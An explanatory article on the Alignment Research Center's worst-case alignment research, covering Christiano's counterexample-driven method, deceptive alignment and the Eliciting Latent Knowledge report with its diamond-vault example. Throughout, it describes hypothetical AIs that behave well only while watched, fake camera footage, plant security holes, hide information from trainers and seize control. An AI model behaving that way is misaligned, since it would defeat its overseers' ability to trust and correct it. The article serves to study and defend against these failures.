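# Worst-Case Theoretical Research on Machine-Learning Systems: An Attempt to Join Theory and Experiment in AI Alignment

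## Up to 2021: two styles of alignment research and a method between them

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Some researchers want a theory of intelligent agents good enough to tell safe designs from unsafe ones, and would rather nobody built powerful systems before having it. Others look for bad behaviour in existing neural networks and test remedies. A smaller group works between these two approaches. They accept that people will build advanced AI by training neural networks, but they reason about those networks mostly on paper, and they want training methods that would work even if the unknown facts about networks turned out to be unfavourable. This work is done mainly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021.

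### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A large network has billions of them. Engineers pick a loss function, which gives each output on each training example a penalty, and write L(θ) for the average penalty when the weights have the values θ. Gradient descent lowers that average step by step. At each step a computer works out the slope of L with respect to every weight, written ∇L(θ), and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

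θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size. In practice, engineers estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). People choose the data, the loss and the general shape of the formula, but SGD sets the formula's parameters, so nobody writes the resulting program by hand.

A low loss at the end of training is evidence only about a network's average performance on data like the training data. Many settings of the weights reach the same low loss but behave differently on other inputs. Suppose every photograph of a wolf in a training set has snow in it. A network that detects snow and a network that detects wolves score equally well, and the loss alone gives no reason to prefer either. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on training against rare failures, states that training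 gives assurance only on average, and only while the inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

A system can perform well on average and still fail disastrously, even if the distribution of its inputs never changes. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano imagined a system that works well except that it tries to kill people in one of every quadrillion decisions. A test on a billion random inputs would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a case, but copies of the system running across the economy could soon make a quadrillion decisions.

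Deceptive alignment is the worst version of the problem. A network that plans has, in effect, an objective that its plans serve, and this objective may differ from the loss that SGD minimised. If the trainers would reject the objective and the network can work out that it is in training, its best plan is to behave well, because bad behaviour would lead SGD to change its weights. The network would then behave well while people trained or watched it, and differently once they stopped. On the training data, nobody can tell it from a network that does what its trainers want, and a bigger test set of the same kind would not help.

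The alignment tax is the extra resources or lost performance that come with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. A method that prevents every disaster by making the product useless has an enormous alignment tax, and a company with competitors probably won't use it.

### Theory first or experiments first

The best-known theorists work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose most prominent figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Filan described their view to Christiano, nobody yet understands the basics, such as what it means for something to be an agent or how an agent should make decisions, and understanding them may make the safety problems easier. The problems MIRI's researchers pose can sound like puzzles. In an introductory talk, for example, MIRI's executive director asked how to give a capable agent the goal of filling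 a cauldron and still have it let people press a suspend button, since a suspended agent can't fill the cauldron.

A serious reason for working this way is that a system may do irreversible harm the first time it fails, so its builders should understand why the design is safe before they run it. Christiano, summarising MIRI's views for Filan's listeners, added two beliefs that make its researchers doubt deep learning (the training of large networks by SGD) in particular. They think that being smart and pursuing a goal cannot be separated, so nobody can extract a network's knowledge without its goals. They also expect ambitious projects to fail at the first attempt.

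MIRI also studied machine learning. Taylor and colleagues (2016) described eight research areas in it and required that solutions still apply to systems far more capable than those of the time. They considered a solution inadequate in the long run if it relied on a system never discovering some fact or strategy. They cited Christiano in the same passage, and his later method keeps this requirement.

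The other style is experimental. DeepMind (2019), Google's AI laboratory, presented its work on robustness as a kind of debugging. The usual practice of training on one data set and testing on another measures only average performance, so its researchers turned to adversarial testing (searching for inputs on which a network fails), robust learning (training it to withstand them) and formal verification (proving that it behaves correctly across a whole range of inputs). In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a good example of this style, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used one network to continue a text and a second to filter out continuations in which somebody gets hurt. They gave people a tool for finding injuries that the filter missed, and trained the filter on what those people found. The filter stood in for future systems in which one failure could be a catastrophe,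 since injuries in generated text are not much of a worry in themselves.

An experimenter can measure whether the filter improved, which is a more definite result than a theorist of agency can usually show. But the networks of 2021 mostly lacked the abilities that would make a failure dangerous. Testing a remedy on a network too weak to deceive anyone doesn't show whether it would work against deception.

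Christiano told Filan that two groups disagreed with him. MIRI's researchers thought he was far too hopeful about aligning deep learning. The other group, people at machine-learning laboratories, was itself divided. Some would be surprised if existing techniques produced an AI that tried to kill anyone, and thought the main danger was getting the basics wrong. Others thought nobody knew what would be hard, so it made sense to prepare to collect good data early. Both MIRI's researchers and the people at the laboratories doubted that he would ever finish a convincing algorithm on paper, and expected him to work for years without progress and then give up.

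### Accepting deep learning

Christiano broke with MIRI's starting point in a November 2016 essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment. He wrote that people might build a machine that matches human abilities by scaling up existing techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In that case, he argued, they may understand alignment no better when they succeed than when they started, so it would be odd to wait to work on it.

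He illustrated the danger with a business run by a program. Engineers know how to train a system by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to raise a numerical reward, and profit is easy to turn into a reward. A strong enough program might make cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also be better at bribery, extortion and lobbying. The shareholders would collect the gains only as long as they kept control of the hardware and the reward signal. Nobody had a method concrete enough to code for training such a system to carry out the shareholders' wishes instead of raising its reward.

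Christiano argued that it was not too early to work on alignment, even though much about the eventual design of AI systems was unknown. In the extreme case, each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. If the most likely design has probability p, a researcher who bets on it makes, in expectation, p times the progress of someone who knew the right design all along. Knowing the design therefore speeds up the work by at most a factor of 1/p. If p is one in four, that factor is four, which is a real loss but hardly a reason to do nothing. The bound applies only to expected progress, and Christiano granted, when a reader asked, that someone who bets on the wrong design may get nothing at all. He also thought that most alignment proposals were still too rough for the details of a design to matter.

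Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10 per cent, which seems cautious today. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, replied that aligning such a system was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that showing a problem is unsolvable requires ruling out every possible solution, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. He added that if the pessimists were right, it was worth finding out for certain, because the world would then need to coordinate to avoid building such a system. His answer influenced the tone of later work.

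AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* helps explain this optimism. Christiano thought many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. He also had a lower bar for success than MIRI. He said MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, whereas he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them.

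### Proposals and stories of their failure

Christiano worked at OpenAI for some years and came to run its language model alignment team. He left at the end of January 2021. His *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, of 26 April 2021, describes a staff of one, working on theory, with plans for a small team. When ARC advertised for researchers in early 2022, it had only two, Christiano and Mark Xu.

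Christiano described how he meant to work in another essay that year, *My research methodology* (2021). It focuses on egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The definition excludes clumsiness, ordinary errors and mediocre advice. Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about networks that nobody knows yet, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. Christiano wanted a training method that does not depend on those facts. He required that nobody be able to tell a plausible story in which the method leads to egregious misalignment, and that the method stay competitive with ordinary training.

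In symbols, he was looking for an algorithm A such that for every plausible world w, A is both safe and competitive in w:

∃A ∀w: Safe(A, w) and Competitive(A, w)

A "world" here includes the facts about what SGD finds. Nobody can check every world, so researchers alternate between two easier tasks: proposing an A and looking for a single world w that breaks it. If they find one, they add it to a list, devise a new A that handles every world on the list, and look again. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, recognised this as a counterexample-guided loop, a familiar technique in computer science.

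In the essay's first worked example, an AI watches the world through cameras and sends commands to motors. One network learns to predict what the cameras will show after any series of commands. People watch the predicted videos and rate the futures in them, and another network learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for the series of commands whose predicted video gets the highest predicted rating.

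This approach could fail when the predicting network models the world better than the raters understand it. Some possible plans gain influence in ways that the network represents plainly but no rater would notice. With enough influence, the AI can tamper with the cameras and stage false scenes in front of them, and a staged future can look better than any real one. The search therefore selects a plan that quietly gathers resources and fakes the footage. For example, an AI asked to design a computing cluster might edit some configuration files to leave a security hole nobody can spot, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attack would corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's speed.

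Christiano thought failures of this kind were fairly likely eventually, but far from certain and possibly a long way off. That was enough for him to reject the proposal and look for another, since nothing in the chain contradicts anything known about the world.

The next candidate gave the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed. Iterated amplification and debate, two schemes for using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, are both of this kind. In the failure story for this approach, a predicting network may come to represent what code is running on a computer that no camera shows, because this helps with prediction. SGD found that knowledge by processing a huge quantity of video, and no assistant can repeat that process in manageable pieces. The assistants therefore cannot tell the raters what the predictor has learned, and the raters again have to judge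 by the footage. ARC's first big problem, eliciting latent knowledge, grew out of this failure.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano said that when he writes such a story down, it has three parts. The first is a sketch of a program that the network might be running, often with question marks where details are missing. The second is a simple imagined world in which that program performs well. The third is an assumption about SGD that fits everything known so far, often that SGD can find the simplest program that reaches a given loss.

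### What counts as plausible

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it is not. They can do this by adding detail until the story contradicts itself or something known about the world. *My research methodology* describes a case where added detail nearly ruled out a story about imitative generalization. This proposal replaces the search over incomprehensible networks with a search over models of the world that a human can understand and use for prediction. In the failure story, the AI describes the world at the level of atoms and reads its data off a simulation of the computer that stores them. Facts about people and their wishes then add nothing to the accuracy of the predictions, so the search does not favor models that include them, and the human ends up with a model that leaves out everything that matters.

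The story is impossible as told, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. But the same difficulty arises in a milder version, where the AI uses a model that is merely lower-level than human concepts, or one that is simpler and alien. Christiano included the example partly to show how strange a story he was prepared to take seriously.

In the comments, a reader offered a general story that seemed to defeat any proposal. In it, the designers fail to consider some circumstance, the network learns a rule of thumb that breaks in that circumstance, and then the circumstance arises. Christiano replied that he would start with that story and ask which rule, which circumstance, and why the result kills people instead of merely going wrong. He would pursue a limited number of such questions before conceding that the story was plausible enough.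 He agreed that deciding when to stop adding detail takes discretion. The reader still liked the method but doubted being able to apply it.

That is a real weakness. In ordinary theoretical computer science, the worst case might be a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, and researchers who disagree about it can write out the graph. They can't do this when the worst case is a whole world. Christiano replies in the essay that cryptographers once worked in the same way, telling stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. Alignment may develop similarly, but in 2021 this was a hope, and whether a story was accepted depended largely on one man's judgement.

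The method can end in two ways. If nobody can find a story in which a precise algorithm fails, somebody should implement it and see how it behaves. If every algorithm fails, the stories may combine into an account of why alignment is impossible in some hard case, which Christiano also counted as a success. A researcher who reaches neither result may add an assumption about the world, state it openly and discard the stories that violate it. Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that appears to work.

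### Why a safe but costly method does not count

The problem would be easy without the demand for competitiveness. Humans could refuse every plan whose workings they cannot follow, and the hidden plot with the cameras would never start. Christiano had explained the drawback on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Humans can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject it and every other plan like it, permanently giving up a large part of what the AI could do.

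An organisation might accept that loss, but its competitors might not. Christiano told Filan that he was most frightened by a situation in which an algorithm's outputs are especially likely both to make money and to lead to disaster, for reasons its owner does not understand. Each company that uses the outputs runs a better business and accepts some yearly chance of catastrophe, and before long these companies are steering everyone else. A safe method with a heavy alignment tax would not stop them.

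Some of his colleagues thought this was excessive. They said that people do not want to destroy the world and would accept aligned systems that were a little slower or a little less capable. Christiano conceded that theory alone may not determine how much slower such systems would be. A theoretical argument might show that the aligned version is slower by only a bounded factor, but it matters a great deal whether that factor is 1.01 or 101, so somebody has to measure it.

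### Three meanings of "worst case"

People in this field use the phrase "worst case" for at least three different things, and some confusion follows.

"Worst case" can refer to the input on which a given trained network behaves worst. DeepMind's researchers meant this when they contrasted average performance with robustness, and so did Ziegler and colleagues when they distinguished low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic, from high-stakes ones.

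"Worst case" can refer to training outcomes. Before anyone has run a training algorithm, a researcher can ask about the worst network that SGD might produce, given how little anyone knows about SGD.

It can also refer to an adversary. Cryptographers assume an opponent who knows something about their defences and picks the most damaging move.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses "worst case" to mean the worst case over the kinds of network that training might produce. In *ARC is hiring!*, it asks for strategies that keep working no matter how far people scale up machine learning or how the resulting models work internally.

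In practice the two meanings overlap. A badly motivated network does damage on particular inputs, quite possibly rare ones, so describing a bad training outcome usually means describing the inputs on which the network fails. Christiano tried to separate the two by working on low-stakes problems first. If no single decision can do much harm, the operators can keep retraining the system as it acts, and rare inputs are no longer an emergency. The remaining problem is to get a good training signal. He doubted that the final solution would be divided this way, but found the division useful for choosing what to work on.

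The slide towards an adversary is harder to prevent, because work on training outcomes keeps running into systems that behave like opponents. In the camera story nobody attacks the human raters, yet a search through millions of plans for the best-looking video finds their blind spots about as well as an attacker would. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues more generally that the "adversary" may be a relatively stupid optimisation process such as SGD. A deceptively aligned network is even more like an opponent, since it takes the trainers' checks into account when it plans.

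Wei Dai, a cryptographer by background, pressed Christiano on this in the comments to *My research methodology*. Cryptography's record had made Dai pessimistic about alignment, and he asked why Christiano was not more pessimistic. Christiano answered that when secure systems fail in practice, theorists could usually have described the attack beforehand, but the builders had other priorities. He also doubted the comparison, because designers of secure systems start out with enemies, while much of alignment is about not creating one. This answer is reasonable up to a point, but it depends on the method succeeding, since the cryptographer's worst case applies once training has produced a capable deceiver.

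### The bridge

The first version of the essay called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange way for a system to fail. One commenter found this description bizarre. The commenter wrote that optimising hard for almost anything produces such failure by default, and that a newcomer would conclude from the sentence that it takes some unusual extra code. Christiano still thought the sentence was fair, but he changed it.

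Another commenter made an analogy to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would collapse as soon as they were built, the commenter argued, but real bridges can be expected to stand because their designs aren't picked at random. Someone replied that this is reassuring only if somebody can sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody could sketch the equivalent for AI.

Christiano then raised an objection to his own view: if asked whether one should be able to design a bridge that does not fall down even in the worst case, his gut response would be "why would that be possible?" His intuition that AI could be different came from software. If opening a malicious file makes your computer log every keystroke and send the log to a stranger, something has gone wrong that careful programming should prevent, whatever the facts about file compression. Insecure software is common, even the default,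 but it is avoidable. Code that searches for ingenious ways to kill its author seemed to him the same kind of mistake.

His questioner contrasted AI with bridges. Any bridge will collapse under a heavy enough load, however well you build it, but there might always be some way of building an AI that avoids the disaster. Christiano's position was close to this. To him the failure looked preventable, and that impression did not seem to depend on any fact that an experiment could overturn.

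This is an intuition, as he acknowledged, but it does explain the narrow target. Nobody should expect a guarantee that an AI gives good advice under all conditions, just as nobody should expect a bridge to bear any load. A guarantee against active deception is a weaker requirement. But the keystroke example also works against him, because programmers can read the code that opens the file and see what it can do, while nobody in 2021 could read a network's weights, which SGD produces, in the same way.

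### Throwing away good news

SGD does not pick at random from all the programs that fit the data. It may produce schemers only rarely, and the concepts inside networks may mostly resemble human ones. A method that has to work "however the facts turn out" cannot rely on any of this, so its practitioners may spend years on a problem that would never arise in a real network.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center reject an algorithm if they can see any plausible story of how it eventually breaks down. In the center's account of its methodology, they admit that this may lead them to overlook methods that work only because real networks have some helpful structure. But it also lets them get through many ideas quickly.

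Christiano's first defence of the method is that it is fast. Someone can think of one way an algorithm could fail in an afternoon, while finding out how it behaves in practice takes a research programme. Toy cases also help, because a method that has to work everywhere has to work in them. Another commenter, on the essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, said that the worst case is often radically easier to think about than any realistic one. Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in distributed computing, was less convinced. He thought that ruling out every plausible story would require understanding the algorithm's behaviour after all, and he worried about solutions that work on toy cases and then fail in practice. Christiano answered that proposals were still failing on toy cases and would keep doing so for a good while, and that finding failures quickly was useful until that stopped.

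His second defence is that a method is more likely to keep working if it does not depend on unknown facts. Nobody in 2021 knew what networks would look like ten years later. An approach that relied on some convenient property of current networks might fail on the next generation, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Some people found his imagined networks too simple to be worth studying. He agreed that real networks will not run tidy programs that simulate physics or deduce theorems, but he thought capable ones would probably do something similar, among much else. He had also never seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a network is complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have some part with a given property, such as a neuron whose behaviour a person can understand, but it is less likely to have that property in every part, which safety tends to require.

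These are good reasons for trying the method, but they do not show that the discarded facts are unimportant. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris warned that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often conflate them. Something similar happens here when the convenience of reasoning about the worst case is confused with the safety concern that it might occur. If SGD avoids deceptive networks by a wide margin, the worst case is still easy to reason about, but the safety argument is much weaker.

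Christiano's most direct answer to the objection is his willingness to relax the worst-case standard. When every algorithm looks doomed, the method lets a researcher adopt an assumption about real networks and continue. He said he would be thrilled if a scheme came to depend on a few clearly defined quantities that people could measure and track as networks grew. The method can therefore use favourable findings about networks, provided somebody can state them precisely enough to rule out particular failure stories. "SGD never finds a program of this kind when a simpler one reaches the same loss" would be precise enough, but much of what experimenters learn about networks is closer to "Networks usually turn out fine", which would not be.

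Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected the practical effort to be orders of magnitude larger. He told Filan that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know whether the theoretical work was going anywhere, and that he could wind it down if it was not.

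## December 2021: the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the story of the staged camera footage into a research problem. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The three asked how to train a network to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer. They abbreviated the problem to ELK and did not claim to have solved it. Most of the report describes training methods that might work, each followed by a situation in which it would fail.

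### The diamond in the vault

The running example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera, other sensors and many moving parts that together can stop a very clever thief. No person can work out how to coordinate the parts, so an AI operates the building. It plans like the camera-watching AI in *My research methodology*. A network called the predictor forecasts the video that each series of actions would produce, and the AI carries out the series whose predicted video people would rate highest.

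As before, some of those series would fool the raters, here by swapping the diamond for a fake or interfering with the camera. But the predictor correctly forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the real one had left the room. It could hardly do that unless its internal state reflected the tampering. In this sense the predictor "knows" about it, and the knowledge is latent because it does not appear in the output.

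More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera. They also disliked having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. They preferred to ask the AI whether the diamond is still in the room. If the answer is no, the raters can reject the plan without knowing how it fools the cameras.

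The reporter, the component that answers questions, is an extra output attached to the predictor, so it can use everything the predictor has already computed. Training it is difficult because people cannot supply correct answers for the situations that matter most, which are the ones that fool them. The obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy situations and hope that it stays honest in the hard ones. For example, a weak AI could run the vault during training, and any tampering it tried would be clumsy enough for everyone to notice.

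### Two reporters with the same loss

At least two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

The cases below are made up to fit the example. The question each time is whether the diamond is in the room.

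| Case | What the video shows | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief tapes a photograph over the lens in plain view, then takes the diamond | A hand, then a photograph | No | No | No |
| In use: a thief takes the diamond behind a flawless false picture | The diamond | None (a person would say yes) | No | Yes |

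If a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and a right answer adds 0, both reporters finish training with a loss of 0. More cases like the first three would not distinguish them, however many were added. The last case would, but it cannot go into the training set because nobody knows its correct label. Which reporter SGD finds therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others when all fit the data equally well.

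Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they favour the human simulator. Suppose the person labelling the third case misses the photograph and writes "yes". The direct translator still answers "no" and is penalized, while the human simulator copies the mistake and is not. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains this to general readers using the example of a chatbot trained to stop repeating superstitions. If the trainers get one answer wrong, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all their examples, but the rule "tell the questioner what he believes" still does.

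Christiano and colleagues set labelling mistakes aside because they thought these were the easier half of the problem. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. If an honest reporter needed only 10,000 training examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave the training set free of mistakes. But a training set without mistakes would only let the honest reporter score as well as the other reporter.

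### A simplified picture of predictor and human

The report models both the predictor and the human as Bayesian networks to describe the reporters more exactly. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "a thief gets in" to "the diamond is gone" means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Inference means using the observed values of a few variables to calculate how likely each value of the others is. The predictor does inference in a huge network, and the human does it in a smaller one with different variables.

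Let s be the state of the predictor's variables after inference, v the predicted video and a the series of actions. Let Q be the step that reads the answer to a question off the human's variables. The two reporters then compute:

direct translator: Q(T(s))

human simulator: Q(I(v, a))

Here T translates the predictor's variables into the human's, and I is the inference a human would make from the video and the actions. For example, the human may have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. T then searches the points for the diamond and picks the human value that covers its location. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" admits that it cannot say in general what T should be, or even why it should exist. It works with cases where the right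 translation is obvious.

Nobody expects a trained network to be a tidy Bayesian network. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" answered this objection with Christiano's usual reply, that a messy network may still do something similar, along with many other things. The paper added that it would be strange for a reporter to stay honest with a messy predictor but fail with a tidy one.

### Better labels

The report presents Christiano's method of alternating between proposals and failure stories as a game between a builder and a breaker. The breaker must show that the network understood the question and gave a clearly false answer, knowing it was false. This rules out quibbles about whether a diamond rebuilt atom by atom is still the same diamond.

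The builder might start by getting labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the case herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of, and she exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer in training and be penalized for it.

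The breaker answers with a more diligent simulator, which checks all hundred flaws and so catches the operator every time. It matches the direct translator on the training data but still uses only human concepts. When conditions later look harmless but the AI is exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter will report that all is well.

So the builder gives the operator AI assistants, which use schemes such as debate or iterated amplification to teach her what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these schemes work perfectly. The operator then labels cases using everything her assistants have taught her.

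The breaker repeats the argument that defeated the assistants in the camera story: SGD may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less compute than any process that resembles science. The report's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger version of it might well take less compute than training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Within the compute budget that competitiveness allows, the assistants may not catch up with the predictor. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human would then score perfectly in training and still miss tampering that depends on what the assistants failed to learn.

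This counterexample depends on the limit on cost. If developers were willing to pay many times more for an aligned system, the assistants might catch up. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that the builder could also respond by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that SGD can learn, but that it was unclear how to make that argument.

### When the concepts do not match

If SGD learns better than science does, people could try to adopt what it finds. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. In the report's version, a computer searches for the changes to the human's Bayesian network that would most improve the human's predictions. The human adopts these changes, operates the vault with the improved network and labels the results.

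This fails much as it did in *My research methodology*. The best network for prediction may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so the human could not use the network to say whether the diamond is safe. The predictor's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to model the world, does not match the human's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls the task of finding how the two correspond "ontology identification", and most of the report is about it.

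"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" described the picture of an AI that thinks in atoms as useful but not very likely. It also described an AI that makes long-range forecasts from strange laws of sociology, without representing what any individual person believes or wants. Its main concern was a mismatch too messy to describe as thinking at a higher or lower level than humans do. It noted that people who look inside large language models find some structures they recognise and many they don't.

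The reporter's task would be easy if one neuron represented "the diamond is in the room", because someone could find that neuron by hand or train a very simple reporter to read it. In the hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal state, and in the worst case that function is more complicated than the predictor itself. A search for the concept can then construct it from scratch, and whoever is searching will believe they found it in the network.

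There is still some reason for hope. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares the situation to aliens handing humanity the code that simulates our universe. Discovering that code through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who had the code and could watch it run might locate themselves in it within a few years. The true correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. The report does not give a procedure for recognising it that would work for any predictor, which was the goal. It also leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5 per cent, and suggests that the rest comes mainly from predictors that contain goal-seeking processes of their own.

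### Penalties on the dishonest reporter

The other approach is to leave the data alone and change what training rewards. Write L(r) for the question-answering loss of a reporter r, and P(r) for a penalty on some feature of how it works. Training then minimises

L(r) + λP(r)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have the same L, so the direct translator wins whenever its P is lower. The builder needs a feature that is always cheaper for honesty.

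Penalising complexity seems a natural way to favour the direct translator, but it can fail when the predictor's concepts are far from ours. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, and the size of that model is fixed. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If a reporter has to count the people in a room, the translation is short when the predictor works with solid bodies, longer when it works with molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields. At some point it is simpler to imitate a person, and the penalty then favours the human simulator.

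Penalising computation time works better. The simulator has to redo a human's reasoning from scratch to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. A bigger predictor makes lookup slower, but it also gives the translator more work to reuse. The penalty reliably favours the translator only if the training questions require very hard inference in the human's network, and they may not. An encrypted message, for instance, poses a very hard inference problem, but both reporters would fail at it equally. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of data might still rescue this strategy, and they left the question open.

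A third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that needs the video looks suspicious. Trainers could penalize each reporter for all the computation behind the internal values it reads. The direct translator can report a theft once the predictor has computed that one occurs, but the human simulator needs the whole video, because a clue might appear late, such as a rip in the false screen in front of the camera.

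This strategy fails if a careful thief tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, whether or not he goes on to take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore finishes sooner than the honest one, receives a smaller penalty and reports that the diamond is safe.

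The report also considers testing how many different predictors a reporter works with. Astral Codex Ten compares this test to giving a translator of Chinese a recording in Japanese or Klingon. If the translation is as smooth as ever, the translator was making it up all along. Similarly, a human simulator works with any predictor that produces a video, while a direct translator should produce gibberish when somebody rearranges the predictor's internals. The breaker answers with a simulator that stores a description of its own predictor and outputs nonsense when used with any other. This description can be short even for an enormous predictor if the predictor is easy to describe, like a physics simulation with countless atoms and a few laws.

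Finally, trainers could compare answers across cases. If a reporter describes tampering in one break-in but denies it in a nearly identical one where the tampering is slightly harder to see, something is wrong. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across many cases, which might be harder than telling the truth. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that some way of cheating always exists and that it might sometimes take little computation, but describes the argument for this as far from watertight.

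Nearly all of these counterexamples assume that translating the predictor's concepts takes more parameters or more time than simulating a person does. The report does not measure either quantity on a trained network, and in 2021 nobody knew how to. For the report's purposes, the assumption only had to be possible, but how much the counterexamples matter in practice depends on how often it is true.

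None of this discouraged them. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss that prefers the direct translator, and several of their penalties now seemed to do that in the simplest cases. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

### What a solution would be for

ARC used the diamond only as an example. In another of the report's stories, the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and to score each cake from 1 to 10. The AI, Cakey, eventually stages a coup and forces everybody to score its cakes 10 forever. Christiano and colleagues hoped to obtain Cakey's skills and knowledge without building Cakey. People would use that knowledge to predict the results of possible actions, and use ELK to find out whether the people in a predicted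 future were really alive and safe. They would then score the predicted results and use the scores to train a different AI. ARC thought that any step might fail and that much of the difficulty lay in ELK.

The plan needs answers only to plain questions. If people stay alive, healthy and free to think, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. This narrow version of ELK does not cover subtle manipulation. For example, a brilliant marketer might pick a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips, though nothing in his life would look wrong at any point. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tentatively suggests a separate approach for such cases, which is to check whether the viewer would have reached the same conclusion after seeing other advertisements that looked just as good to him beforehand.

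Even if everything worked, the final training step might produce a deceptively aligned network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that the same techniques should help there, because that problem also requires preferring an honest network to a dishonest one with the same loss.

### The contest of early 2022

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to propose a solution, and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest*, the main purpose was to find researchers ARC might hire. An early round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists awards totaling $70,000 to eight of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals in total. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

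To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had published. ARC then described a new counterexample for each winning family of ideas, so a prize meant that the proposal had forced the breaker to make a more pessimistic assumption about the world. ARC did not regard any proposal as a solution.

The largest group of winners wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should carry more useful information than a simulator's. But a dishonest reporter could hide the information in its choice of words. Several entrants blocked this by stripping out everything except the meaning. The reporter could still encode the information in its answers about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

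Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that answers be required to change continuously. Suppose a thief raises a false screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. At some point the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives much the same answer before and after that point, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Trainers could therefore penalise sudden changes of answer between nearly identical internal states. This method fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes.

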